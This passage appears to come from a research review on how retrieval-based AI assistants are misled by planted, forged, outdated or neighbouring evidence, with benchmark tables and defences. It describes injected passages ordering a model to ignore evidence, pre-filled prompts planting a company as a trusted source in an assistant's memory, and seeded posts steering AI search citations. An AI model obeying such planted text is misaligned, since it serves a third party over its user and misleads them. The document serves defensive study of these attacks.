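| Hidden instructions | a page with a hidden order to recommend a rival shop | yes, or at least an unfair advantage | an order is neither true nor false | obeys somebody other than its user | a system that separates documents from instructions |
| Planted falsehood | the forged page with a 90-day limit | yes | yes | believes a false claim | a check of the claim or its publisher |
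| Planted truth about another case | a page about the Outlet's 14-day limit, which a rival wrote to match questions about Tarnwell | yes | no | applies the claim to the wrong company | a comparison of the page with the details of the question |
| Genuine outdated document | Tarnwell's 2023 policy | no | not for 2023 | applies the claim to the wrong year | a check of when the policy was in force |
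| The model's own earlier mistake | an earlier reply that gave 60 days for 2025 | no | yes | treats its own reply as evidence | a new answer from the policy, without the earlier reply |

Text that an attacker plants can be true, and false text can come from a model's own mistake. Looking for attackers would therefore miss the model's mistake, looking for false claims would miss the planted truth, and both would miss the outdated policy.

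Real attacks can combine several cases. Some of the prompts Microsoft found told an assistant to remember a company and also supplied a full set of marketing claims about it.

### Why a text gains authority from being in the context

A model receives its instructions, the user's question and any documents as text in the same context. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey of research up to June 2026, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify this as a weakness of fact-checking models, because an attacker can use the untrusted material to influence the model before it starts to judge the claim.

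Retrieval is useful because models rely on their context, but as Zhurekbay and colleagues explain, this reliance also lets a planted passage override accurate information the model learned in training. An attacker can even disguise the planted text as a correction of the record.

A model can also take its own mistakes as evidence. Wei and colleagues warn that an agent that browses the web, uses tools or works with other agents may carry an error through many later steps. Suppose Tarnwell's assistant misreads the policy and saves "60 days for 2025" as a note. In the next conversation, that note looks like any other stored fact, even though nobody has attacked the system. Nam and colleagues measured a similar effect when they left wrong answers in a conversation, although they did not test saved notes.

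### Resisting instructions doesn't stop false facts

If Tarnwell's assistant never obeyed orders in retrieved pages, it would be protected from hidden instructions but not from the forged page, which contains none. The page only states a 90-day limit, and the assistant's job is to answer from such statements.

*GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference directly, using a benchmark of 638 claims about politics, entertainment, science, medicine, history and everyday life. A system must label each claim as true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. People checked the correct labels. The system received three documents for each claim, and the researchers replaced none, one, two or all three with planted ones.

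They used four kinds of planted document:

- fluent passages that argue for the wrong conclusion
- passages that support a wrong label chosen in advance, in the manner of PoisonedRAG
- real documents with altered facts, such as a different name, date or quantity
- passages that tell the system to ignore the other evidence and give a particular label

The researchers tested two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4, each with four methods of checking claims. In the simplest method, the model makes a single judgement. In another, STEEL, it assesses the evidence in several stages. The table shows the percentage of claims given exactly the right label under these two methods, for altered facts and for instructions.

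| Model and method | Nothing planted | One document with altered facts | Three with altered facts | One document with instructions | Three with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, single judgement | 52.7 | 39.2 | 8.8 | 47.5 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek, STEEL | 52.5 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 52.5 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.4, single judgement | 50.2 | 38.7 | 18.2 | 40.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4, STEEL | 53.9 | 32.9 | 6.3 | 52.5 | 42.8 |

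One document containing instructions barely affected STEEL, but one with altered facts lowered its performance by 21 to 22 points. Wang and colleagues think STEEL resisted the instructions because of its separate stages, which can detect text that looks like an instruction and keep the final decision apart from the raw documents. The stages did not protect against a wrong number in an otherwise normal document. With one altered document, STEEL did worse than a single judgement.

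Altered facts were also the most harmful kind of planted evidence on average. Average accuracy across all eight pairings of a model and a method was 51% with nothing planted, 41% with one planted document containing instructions, and 28% with one containing altered facts. When all three documents were planted, altered facts still did more harm on average, but only because STEEL was so effective against instructions. Without STEEL, average accuracy was lower with instructions (7.5%) than with altered facts (9.7%).

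The low scores partly reflect the strict scoring, which counts "mostly true" as wrong when the correct label is "true". With partial credit for near misses, the systems scored 77% to 85% when no documents were planted. The tests with three planted documents are a weak measure of judgement, because the system has no genuine evidence and can rely only on its memory. The researchers ran each combination only once.

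A document with altered facts looks much like an outdated one. Without its date, Tarnwell's 2023 policy can't be told apart from a copy of the 2025 policy in which somebody changed "30" to "60". But none of the four kinds of planted evidence in *GPE* is a genuine outdated document or a true statement about another case, so the benchmark can't show whether a method that resists altered facts would also handle these kinds of text.

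### Fact checks and filters

A fact check could catch the forged page, but its result for an outdated page depends on how the claim is worded. "Tarnwell allowed 60 days in 2023" is true, so a check of that claim would accept the page. "Tarnwell allows 60 days" is false today, so a check of that claim would reject the page, even for a customer who bought a tent in 2023. The check has to include the date in the user's question, which means it also tests whether the page applies to that question.

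The same limit applies to planted truths, because they contain no false claim to catch.

Some defences look for signs of tampering instead. Attackers optimised early planted passages only to rank highly in a search, so the passages were often incoherent and filters could look for odd text. Qazi and colleagues tested whether this still works when a language model writes fluent false evidence. They added five false sentences per claim to the evidence for two fact-checking datasets, which made up 3.1% and 7.4% of the sentences. RAGDefender, a filter with a reported detection accuracy of 94% on earlier attacks, caught only 27% to 38% of the false sentences.

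The researchers' own filter, GLAD, caught 70% to 86%. It compares the passages that a search returns and removes those least like the others in meaning or vocabulary. Comparing vocabulary alone did harm because it mostly removed genuine evidence, but adding it to the comparison of meaning improved detection.

A filter of this kind could make the problem of outdated evidence worse. If a search returns four copies of Tarnwell's 2023 policy and one copy of the 2025 policy, the current page is the one that differs from the rest. Qazi and colleagues did not test this situation. They also added the false sentences only to the evidence used to train a small classifier, so their results don't show how a large model would respond to such sentences while answering a question.

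Wei and colleagues matched published attacks on evidence with published defences. They found defences against fabricated evidence and against passages that target a particular claim, but none aimed directly at several other attacks, including planted text that works across many topics and manipulation of the search itself. Their comparison covers only research on misinformation, so suitable defences may exist elsewhere.

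Manipulating the search can also make the right evidence harder to find. If an attacker crowds Tarnwell's 2025 policy out of the results, the model lacks the evidence it needs, even if it never relies on a planted claim.

### Attempts to steer real assistants

Companies are already trying to influence what assistants remember. In 60 days of monitoring links in emails, Microsoft found about 50 different prompts meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Most were behind buttons for summarising a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarise the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source.

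Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group, and one of the businesses was a security vendor. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. It reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

These prompts also show a limit of separating documents from instructions. The hidden request appears in the box where the user normally types, so a system designed to follow instructions from the user but not from web pages might follow it. Microsoft's listed safeguards include showing users what their assistant has saved, which could reveal the planted note.

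Other people publish text for assistants to find. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept that did not exist on the web and wrote about it on public sites, using normal accounts and no hidden instructions. They tested ten AI search products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's, and eight cited the posts within seven days.

The posts also contained invented names, phrases and figures, so the researchers could trace any that appeared in an answer to their own text. Outside auditors usually can't tell whether an answer came from a page or from the model's memory, and this method partly solves that problem. In the strongest case, the invented details appeared in 65.7% of later answers.

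However, an invented concept is an easy target because no genuine page contradicts the planted ones. The result doesn't show that a few posts could change an answer about a well-documented subject, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that they can reliably steer arbitrary answers. Their wider survey does suggest why planted posts can reach answers. The products drew many of their citations from a few sites, and a new user could fairly easily open an account and post on 15 of the 22 publishing platforms the researchers tested.

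Vendors also sell this service. Liu and colleagues paid one $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts, and one AI search product cited the vendor's material within an hour. This was a single purchase, so we can't estimate the industry's success rate from it.

News reports describe similar results with products and people:

- Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes a researcher who invented a brand of deodorant, which ChatGPT then recommended ahead of genuine ones.
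- Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, which he had made up.

Much of this activity is ordinary marketing. According to Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results*, a growing number of small and medium-sized firms pay for favourable mentions by chatbots, and the products they promote are often worthwhile. Google told Mint that its systems filter and check data to prevent large-scale manipulation, and OpenAI said it works to detect sources with low credibility.

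A filter for low credibility might not stop a reputable firm from misusing true statements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a seller could publish accurate pages that closely match what shoppers ask for but fail an important requirement. A shopper who wants a tent under two kilograms might then get a recommendation for a heavier one, based on a page that states its weight correctly. They present this as a risk, not as something they observed.

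Scam sites are a more serious problem for shoppers. Landymore reports on a test by the company Podqi, which asked three chatbots about shopping for some 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. The operators of these sites want to deceive shoppers, but the test doesn't show whether they wrote their pages with chatbots in mind.

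### Is outdated evidence a form of poisoning?

Researchers use the word "poisoning" in different ways. Ahmed and colleagues use it when a genuine old document that nobody planted overturns a correct answer. For Microsoft, memory poisoning requires an outside actor, and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes it. Wei and colleagues define the related word "misinformation" more broadly, as false or misleading information regardless of intent. This could include an outdated page, although their survey is mainly about attacks.

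Using "poisoning" broadly has some advantages. A customer who gets the wrong refund limit suffers the same loss whether the page was forged or merely old. Researchers can measure both effects by comparing answers with and without the page. The company may also see only the wrong answer at first, without knowing whether anyone caused it on purpose. Security teams that test only for deliberate attacks may miss the more ordinary failures caused by outdated pages.

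But the word "poisoning" suggests deliberate tampering, which can lead people to look for the wrong cause. Checking new documents for tampering would not have caught Tarnwell's 2023 policy, because the page was genuine and correct when it was added to the collection. It became misleading later, without being edited, when the company changed its policy. Preventing that error requires tracking which policies are still in force, while preventing the forgery requires controlling who can add documents and checking where they came from.

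Responsibility also differs. The forger is to blame for the 90-day page, even if the assistant's operator should have had better defences. Tarnwell is responsible for the 2023 page because it left the page online without a notice, and so is whoever built an assistant that ignores dates. Calling both cases poisoning could let a company describe its own poor maintenance as an attack.

It is therefore clearer to keep "poisoning" for text that somebody planted and to use a neutral term, such as overturn rate, for the effect on answers. Some cases will still be hard to classify. Some of the risky sites in Podqi's test used the names of retailers that no longer exist. A chatbot might recommend such a site partly because it learned, correctly at the time, that the shop was trustworthy, so the scammer would be exploiting an outdated fact.

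## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

Removing or retiring the outdated version before the model reads it produced the largest measured gains. This requires software that can identify the outdated version, and that step accounts for most of the added work and many of the failures. Instructing the model takes less work but is less reliable, and one instruction to check the evidence made models accept more false claims.

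### Updating old notes when new ones arrive

Chao and colleagues built a prototype called CUPMEM that does most of its work when it saves a message. It works as follows:

1. A language model extracts anything that changes the user's situation, such as a broken leg, and files it under a fixed heading, such as health or transport.
2. The system gathers older notes that the change might affect. It looks under the same heading, under related ones and among a limited number of other notes, so the broken leg can lead it to the note about cycling to work.
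3. A language model decides whether each older note still holds, has lapsed, needs replacing or has become uncertain. Lapsed notes stay in the store with a label.
4. When the user asks a question, the system answers only from notes that still hold, and it rejects requests that assume a lapsed one.

With GPT-4o mini, CUPMEM answered 68.0% of the benchmark's queries correctly. The model alone scored 8.7%, and five existing memory systems using the same model scored between 5.1% and 17.8%. Most of the gain came from direct questions (about 90% correct) and requests with a false premise (about 77%). On everyday requests, CUPMEM scored 32% when the change concerned the same thing and 43% when it affected something else. Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system scored higher in both cases.

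CUPMEM also needs extra model calls for each new conversation, even if nobody ever asks about its contents. Chao and colleagues fixed the headings before the test and did not use the benchmark to choose them. However, they designed both the benchmark and the prototype, so an independent test would be useful.

A simpler approach is to overwrite a statement when a newer one about the same fact arrives. In *StaleBench*, readers could nearly always answer from the resulting context, but the software first has to recognise that two statements concern the same fact. This is easy when both give a full name, but harder when the later one uses a short form, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the current statement came first.

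| How the software matches statements | Full names throughout | Short forms after the first mention |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a list of names | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| Approximate spelling match with the list | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| Perfect matching | 97.9 | 82.7 |

Even with perfect matching, accuracy fell when the store used short forms of names, because the search still had to connect them with the full names in the questions. When the store kept every version, applying the approximate matcher to the question raised accuracy from 71.4% to 83.1%. Matching at storage removes old versions, while matching the question helps the search find the right subject. A system can do both, since matching the question needs no additional data.

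Overwriting can also destroy correct information. *StaleBench* rebuilt ERASE, a method that edits stored facts when new ones arrive, and found that it also edited a neighbouring fact when used with the smaller of two models. Similarly, news of Tarnwell's 30-day limit might overwrite the Outlet's 14-day limit. Deleting the 60-day limit would also leave the assistant unable to help somebody who bought a tent in 2023. Keeping the old statement with the dates when it applied avoids that loss, provided the search uses those dates.

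### Ranking pages by relevance and date

Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that takes the four documents most similar to the question and scores each one with a fixed formula:

*s* = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement.

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about one rule superseding another, and 0 otherwise.

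Suppose Tarnwell's 2023 page has a similarity of 0.82 and its 2025 page 0.80, and neither mentions a replacement. If the index covers only those years, the 2025 page ranks first, with a score of 0.90 against 0.41. If the index goes back to 2005, the 2023 page has a recency of 0.9 and its score rises to 0.86, still below the 2025 page's 0.90. If somebody has swapped the two dates, the outdated page ranks first.

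The test index held one current and two outdated documents for each question. The table shows the percentage of answers that were not current, first with similarity search alone and then with the re-ranker.

| Subject | Model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Qwen 7B | 64.0 → 54.0 | 67.0 → 66.0 |
| Law | GPT-4o | 70.0 → 61.0 | 75.0 → 71.0 |
| Medicine | Qwen 7B | 60.9 → 56.3 | 59.8 → 57.5 |
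| Medicine | GPT-4o | 62.1 → 52.9 | 49.4 → 50.6 |

With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10.0 points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Without dates, none of the changes was significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any subject, which was worse than similarity search alone.

More than half of the answers were still wrong after re-ranking with correct dates. One likely reason is that the models were prompted to follow the document they received. The rates also appear to cover all 100 legal and 87 medical questions, including those the models would have got wrong without a document, so they are not strictly overturn rates.

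In an earlier test under ideal conditions, where the current document carried a correct date, a date rule reduced overturned answers from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for Claude. Ahmed and colleagues do not treat this as a realistic estimate.

The formula doesn't use the date in the question, so it would rank the 2025 policy first even for a customer asking about a purchase made in 2023.

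### Labelling the outdated version or removing it

If both versions reach the prompt, the software can label them or settle the conflict before the model reads them. Hu and Ramachandran presented the same conflict to their four Qwen3 models in three ways: with both notes unmarked, with each note's source and date given, and with the outdated note removed. The table shows the percentage of correct actions.

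| Model | Unmarked | Source and date shown | Outdated note removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 49 | 79 | 95 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 43 | 72 | 100 |
| Qwen3 4B | 37 | 90 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41 | 95 | 100 |

Labels helped every model, but only the two larger ones reached 90%. The sizes of the gains are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 46 points for the 1.7B model. The last column is an upper limit, because the researchers knew which note was outdated. Real software would sometimes remove the wrong note, and nothing in the model's input would then reveal the mistake.

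Labels also misled the same models when an outdated note carried a later date than the current value. Marking the current value as authoritative reduced adoption of the outdated note by 42 points in the 4B model and 33 in the 8B model, but by only 6 points in the 0.6B model and not at all in the 1.7B model. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and in some settings it increased adoption.

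A stated end date helps more than a publication date, as the near-perfect results of the 70B and 72B models showed, but somebody has to find the end date and keep it correct.

### Telling the model to check the evidence

Instructions can also address the use of neighbouring evidence. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question and its constraints fixed, and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. They ran 100 XBench questions three times with and without this instruction.

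With the instruction, adoption of the neighbouring answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, 0.7 to 12.0 points, only just excludes zero. When there were no neighbouring records, the instruction did not noticeably reduce accuracy, which was 64.3% with it and 64.0% without it.

The instruction cut adoption of the neighbouring answer by 6.4 points, but accuracy with the neighbouring records rose by only 1.7 points, from 52.0% to 53.7%. The share of other failures must therefore have grown by 4.7 points, because few of the runs that stopped returning the neighbouring answer gave the right one instead.

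A different checking instruction, the Verify prompt in *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), did harm. The paper tested prompts on questions about dated news events, each with three passages written by a language model. One passage supported the right answer, one supported a false answer and one left the question open. The baseline prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to give the answer it believed correct. Verify told it to check whether the passage was reliable and then answer from the passage or abstain.

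The table shows results for about 1,800 questions on events that took place before the models' training data ended, in percent.

| Model | False answer adopted, baseline | False answer adopted, Verify | Right with true passage, baseline | Right with true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 65.8 |
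| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |

Verify made all five models worse with both kinds of passage. One question asked which caucus two members of the US Congress tried to form in April 2021. With the baseline prompt, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" with either passage. With Verify, it took "Freedom First Caucus" from the false passage and abstained when given the true one.

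Verify combines a check with a rule that the passage takes priority over the model's knowledge. To separate their effects, Lai and Huang used 902 questions about events after the models' training data ended. The rule alone made models adopt false answers more often, and adding the check reduced this in all five models tested. The rule therefore seems to have caused the harm, while the check offset part of it.

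A third prompt warned the model that passages might mislead and told it to prioritise its own knowledge. On the earlier events, this prompt restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the answers that Verify had displaced, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than a point. However, the false passages were invented rather than outdated. A prompt that favours memory could cause errors when the model's memory is outdated, as it would be for a model that had learned only Tarnwell's 60-day limit.

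### Changing how much a model relies on context

Developers can also change the model or how it produces text. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods for increasing or reducing reliance on context, using up to nine language models and three datasets. The costs in the table are ratings from that paper. Tuning is the work needed before use, and running cost is the extra computation for each answer.

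| Method | How it works | Aim | Tuning cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | trains the model on relevant, irrelevant, false and empty contexts | both following and resisting | high | low |
| Prompting | picks the best of 12 prompts | both | low | medium |
| Multi-agent | uses separate model calls to judge relevance and check the answer | both | none | high |
| PH3 +context | switches off attention heads that favour memory | follow context | high | low |
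| COIECD | adjusts word probabilities when it detects a conflict | follow context | medium | medium |
| PH3 +memory | switches off attention heads that favour context | resist irrelevant context | high | low |
| ACD | mixes the probabilities with and without context according to their uncertainty | resist irrelevant context | none | medium |

Most of the methods did not work well when they had to handle relevant, contradictory and irrelevant passages together. A method might help a model ignore irrelevant text but also make it use relevant text less. Many methods also did better on simple artificial examples than on realistic ones, so tests with invented facts may overstate how much a method would help in a working system.

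A model gets credit on the benchmark's main score for giving a relevant passage's answer when the passage contradicts the model's memory. It would therefore get credit for adopting 60 days from Tarnwell's 2023 page. The benchmark measures accuracy separately.

### Why the right default depends on the collection

Just as a source helps a model only if it is right often enough, the choice between following the context and trusting memory depends on how often the context is wrong. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, score a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. If *f* is the share of contexts that are right, a fixed rule has the average score

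*S*(*f*) = *f* · *S*<sub>right</sub> + (1 − *f*) · *S*<sub>wrong</sub>,

where *S*<sub>right</sub> and *S*<sub>wrong</sub> are its average scores with right and wrong contexts. This is a straight line, so a rule that does well with right contexts and badly with wrong ones loses steadily as the collection gets worse.

Suppose Tarnwell's assistant can search two collections. Staff check the help pages every week, so the page it finds is wrong for the question only 2% of the time. It also has an archive of old support emails, where this happens 40% of the time. Two invented rules behave as follows:

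- **Follow the page.** With a right page, this gives 95 right answers and 3 wrong ones per 100 questions, a score of 92. With a wrong page, it gives 5 right and 85 wrong, a score of −80.
- **Prefer memory.** With a right page, this gives 70 right and 15 wrong, a score of 55. With a wrong page, it gives 50 right and 30 wrong, a score of 20.

| Rule | Help pages, 2% wrong | Email archive, 40% wrong |
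|---|---|---|
| Follow the page | 88.6 | 23.2 |
| Prefer memory | 54.3 | 41.0 |

For example, following the page scores 0.6 × 92 − 0.4 × 80 = 23.2 for the archive. This rule is much better than preferring memory for the help pages, but worse for the archive. With these numbers, the two rules score the same when about 27% of pages are wrong.

The calculation assumes that the model responds to a right or wrong page in the same way in both collections. That may not hold, since an old email might be less persuasive than a formal policy page.

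A system can do better than either rule if it also weighs evidence about the particular question. Suppose the model's memory is right half the time, whether or not the page is right. When they conflict and one of them is right, the odds that it is the page are 49 to 1 for the help pages and 1.5 to 1 for the archive. Suppose also that the model gives the same answer from memory six times in a row, and that this is ten times as likely when its memory is right as when the page is right. The odds become 4.9 to 1 in favour of the help page, but almost 7 to 1 in favour of memory over the archived email, so the assistant should treat the same disagreement differently in the two collections.

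Both sources can also be wrong. Under Pham and Tran's scoring, a system should answer only if its best candidate is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold depends on the penalty for an error. If a wrong answer lost nine times as much as a right one gained, the system should answer only when that likelihood is above 90%.

To test the argument, Pham and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE from questions about a public database of facts. Each question comes with the correct facts, with one needed fact missing, with that fact replaced by a false one, or with both the true and false versions. None of the thirteen existing methods they tested did well with both right and wrong contexts. With Qwen3.5 35B, methods that followed the context or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 with right contexts and −57 to −74 with wrong ones.

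One of these methods, AdaCAD, gives the context more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. With Llama 3.1 8B, it had the highest score with right contexts, 66.8 compared with 55.7 for the unmodified model. But when the context was wrong, it gave wrong answers to 69.7% of the questions the model could answer unaided, compared with 19.9% for the unmodified model. A large change in the predictions shows that the context differs from what the model has memorised, but it doesn't show which is right. AdaCAD's average weight for wrong contexts was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or not (0.367).

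Pham and Tran's own system prompts the model six times for statements from memory about the question. A small trained network estimates how reliable each statement is. The model then gives one answer from the context and one from memory. A selector uses the operator's estimate of how often contexts are right to choose one of the answers or abstain. The overall score was 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods.

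The system needs several extra model runs for every question, and it did not help where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. It did better across different mixtures of right and wrong contexts, but the researchers supplied the true share of right contexts in those tests. An operator would have to estimate that share, for instance by checking the pages retrieved for a sample of real questions. If 4 out of 200 pages were wrong, the estimated share of wrong pages would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 5%. The share may also differ by topic, because refund limits change more often than shop addresses.

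### Testing the same questions with different evidence

Ahmed and colleagues recommend testing retrieval in both directions, with current documents that could correct a model and outdated ones that could mislead it. Using the same questions throughout, as GRACE and *FutureBench* do, keeps differences between questions from affecting the comparison. Neither benchmark includes genuine outdated documents or true answers to neighbouring questions, however. A fuller test of the Tarnwell question would include these conditions:

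| Evidence | What the model receives | Acceptable response | Main error to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the question alone | 30 days, or abstain | a wrong limit from memory |
| Current | the 2025 policy | 30 days | ignoring the page or abstaining |
| Outdated | the 2023 policy | 30 days, or abstain | 60 days |
| Same page, earlier question | the 2023 policy, for a purchase in 2023 | 60 days | rejecting a page that applies |
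| Neighbouring | the Outlet's policy | 30 days, or abstain | 14 days |
| Missing | Tarnwell's page on delivery times | 30 days, or abstain | an unsupported limit |
| Current and outdated | both Tarnwell policies | 30 days | 60 days |

A model that always follows the page gives wrong answers when the evidence is outdated or neighbouring. A model that always abstains leaves questions unanswered even when the policy is current, and one that always prefers the newest rule gets the 2023 purchase wrong.

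For each condition, researchers should report right answers, adoptions, abstentions and other errors separately, and repeat the runs to measure chance variation. To estimate the effect on a particular product, they could weight each condition by how often it occurs in that product's searches. They should also repeat the outdated condition with a wrong date on the page, since several remedies depend on correct dates.
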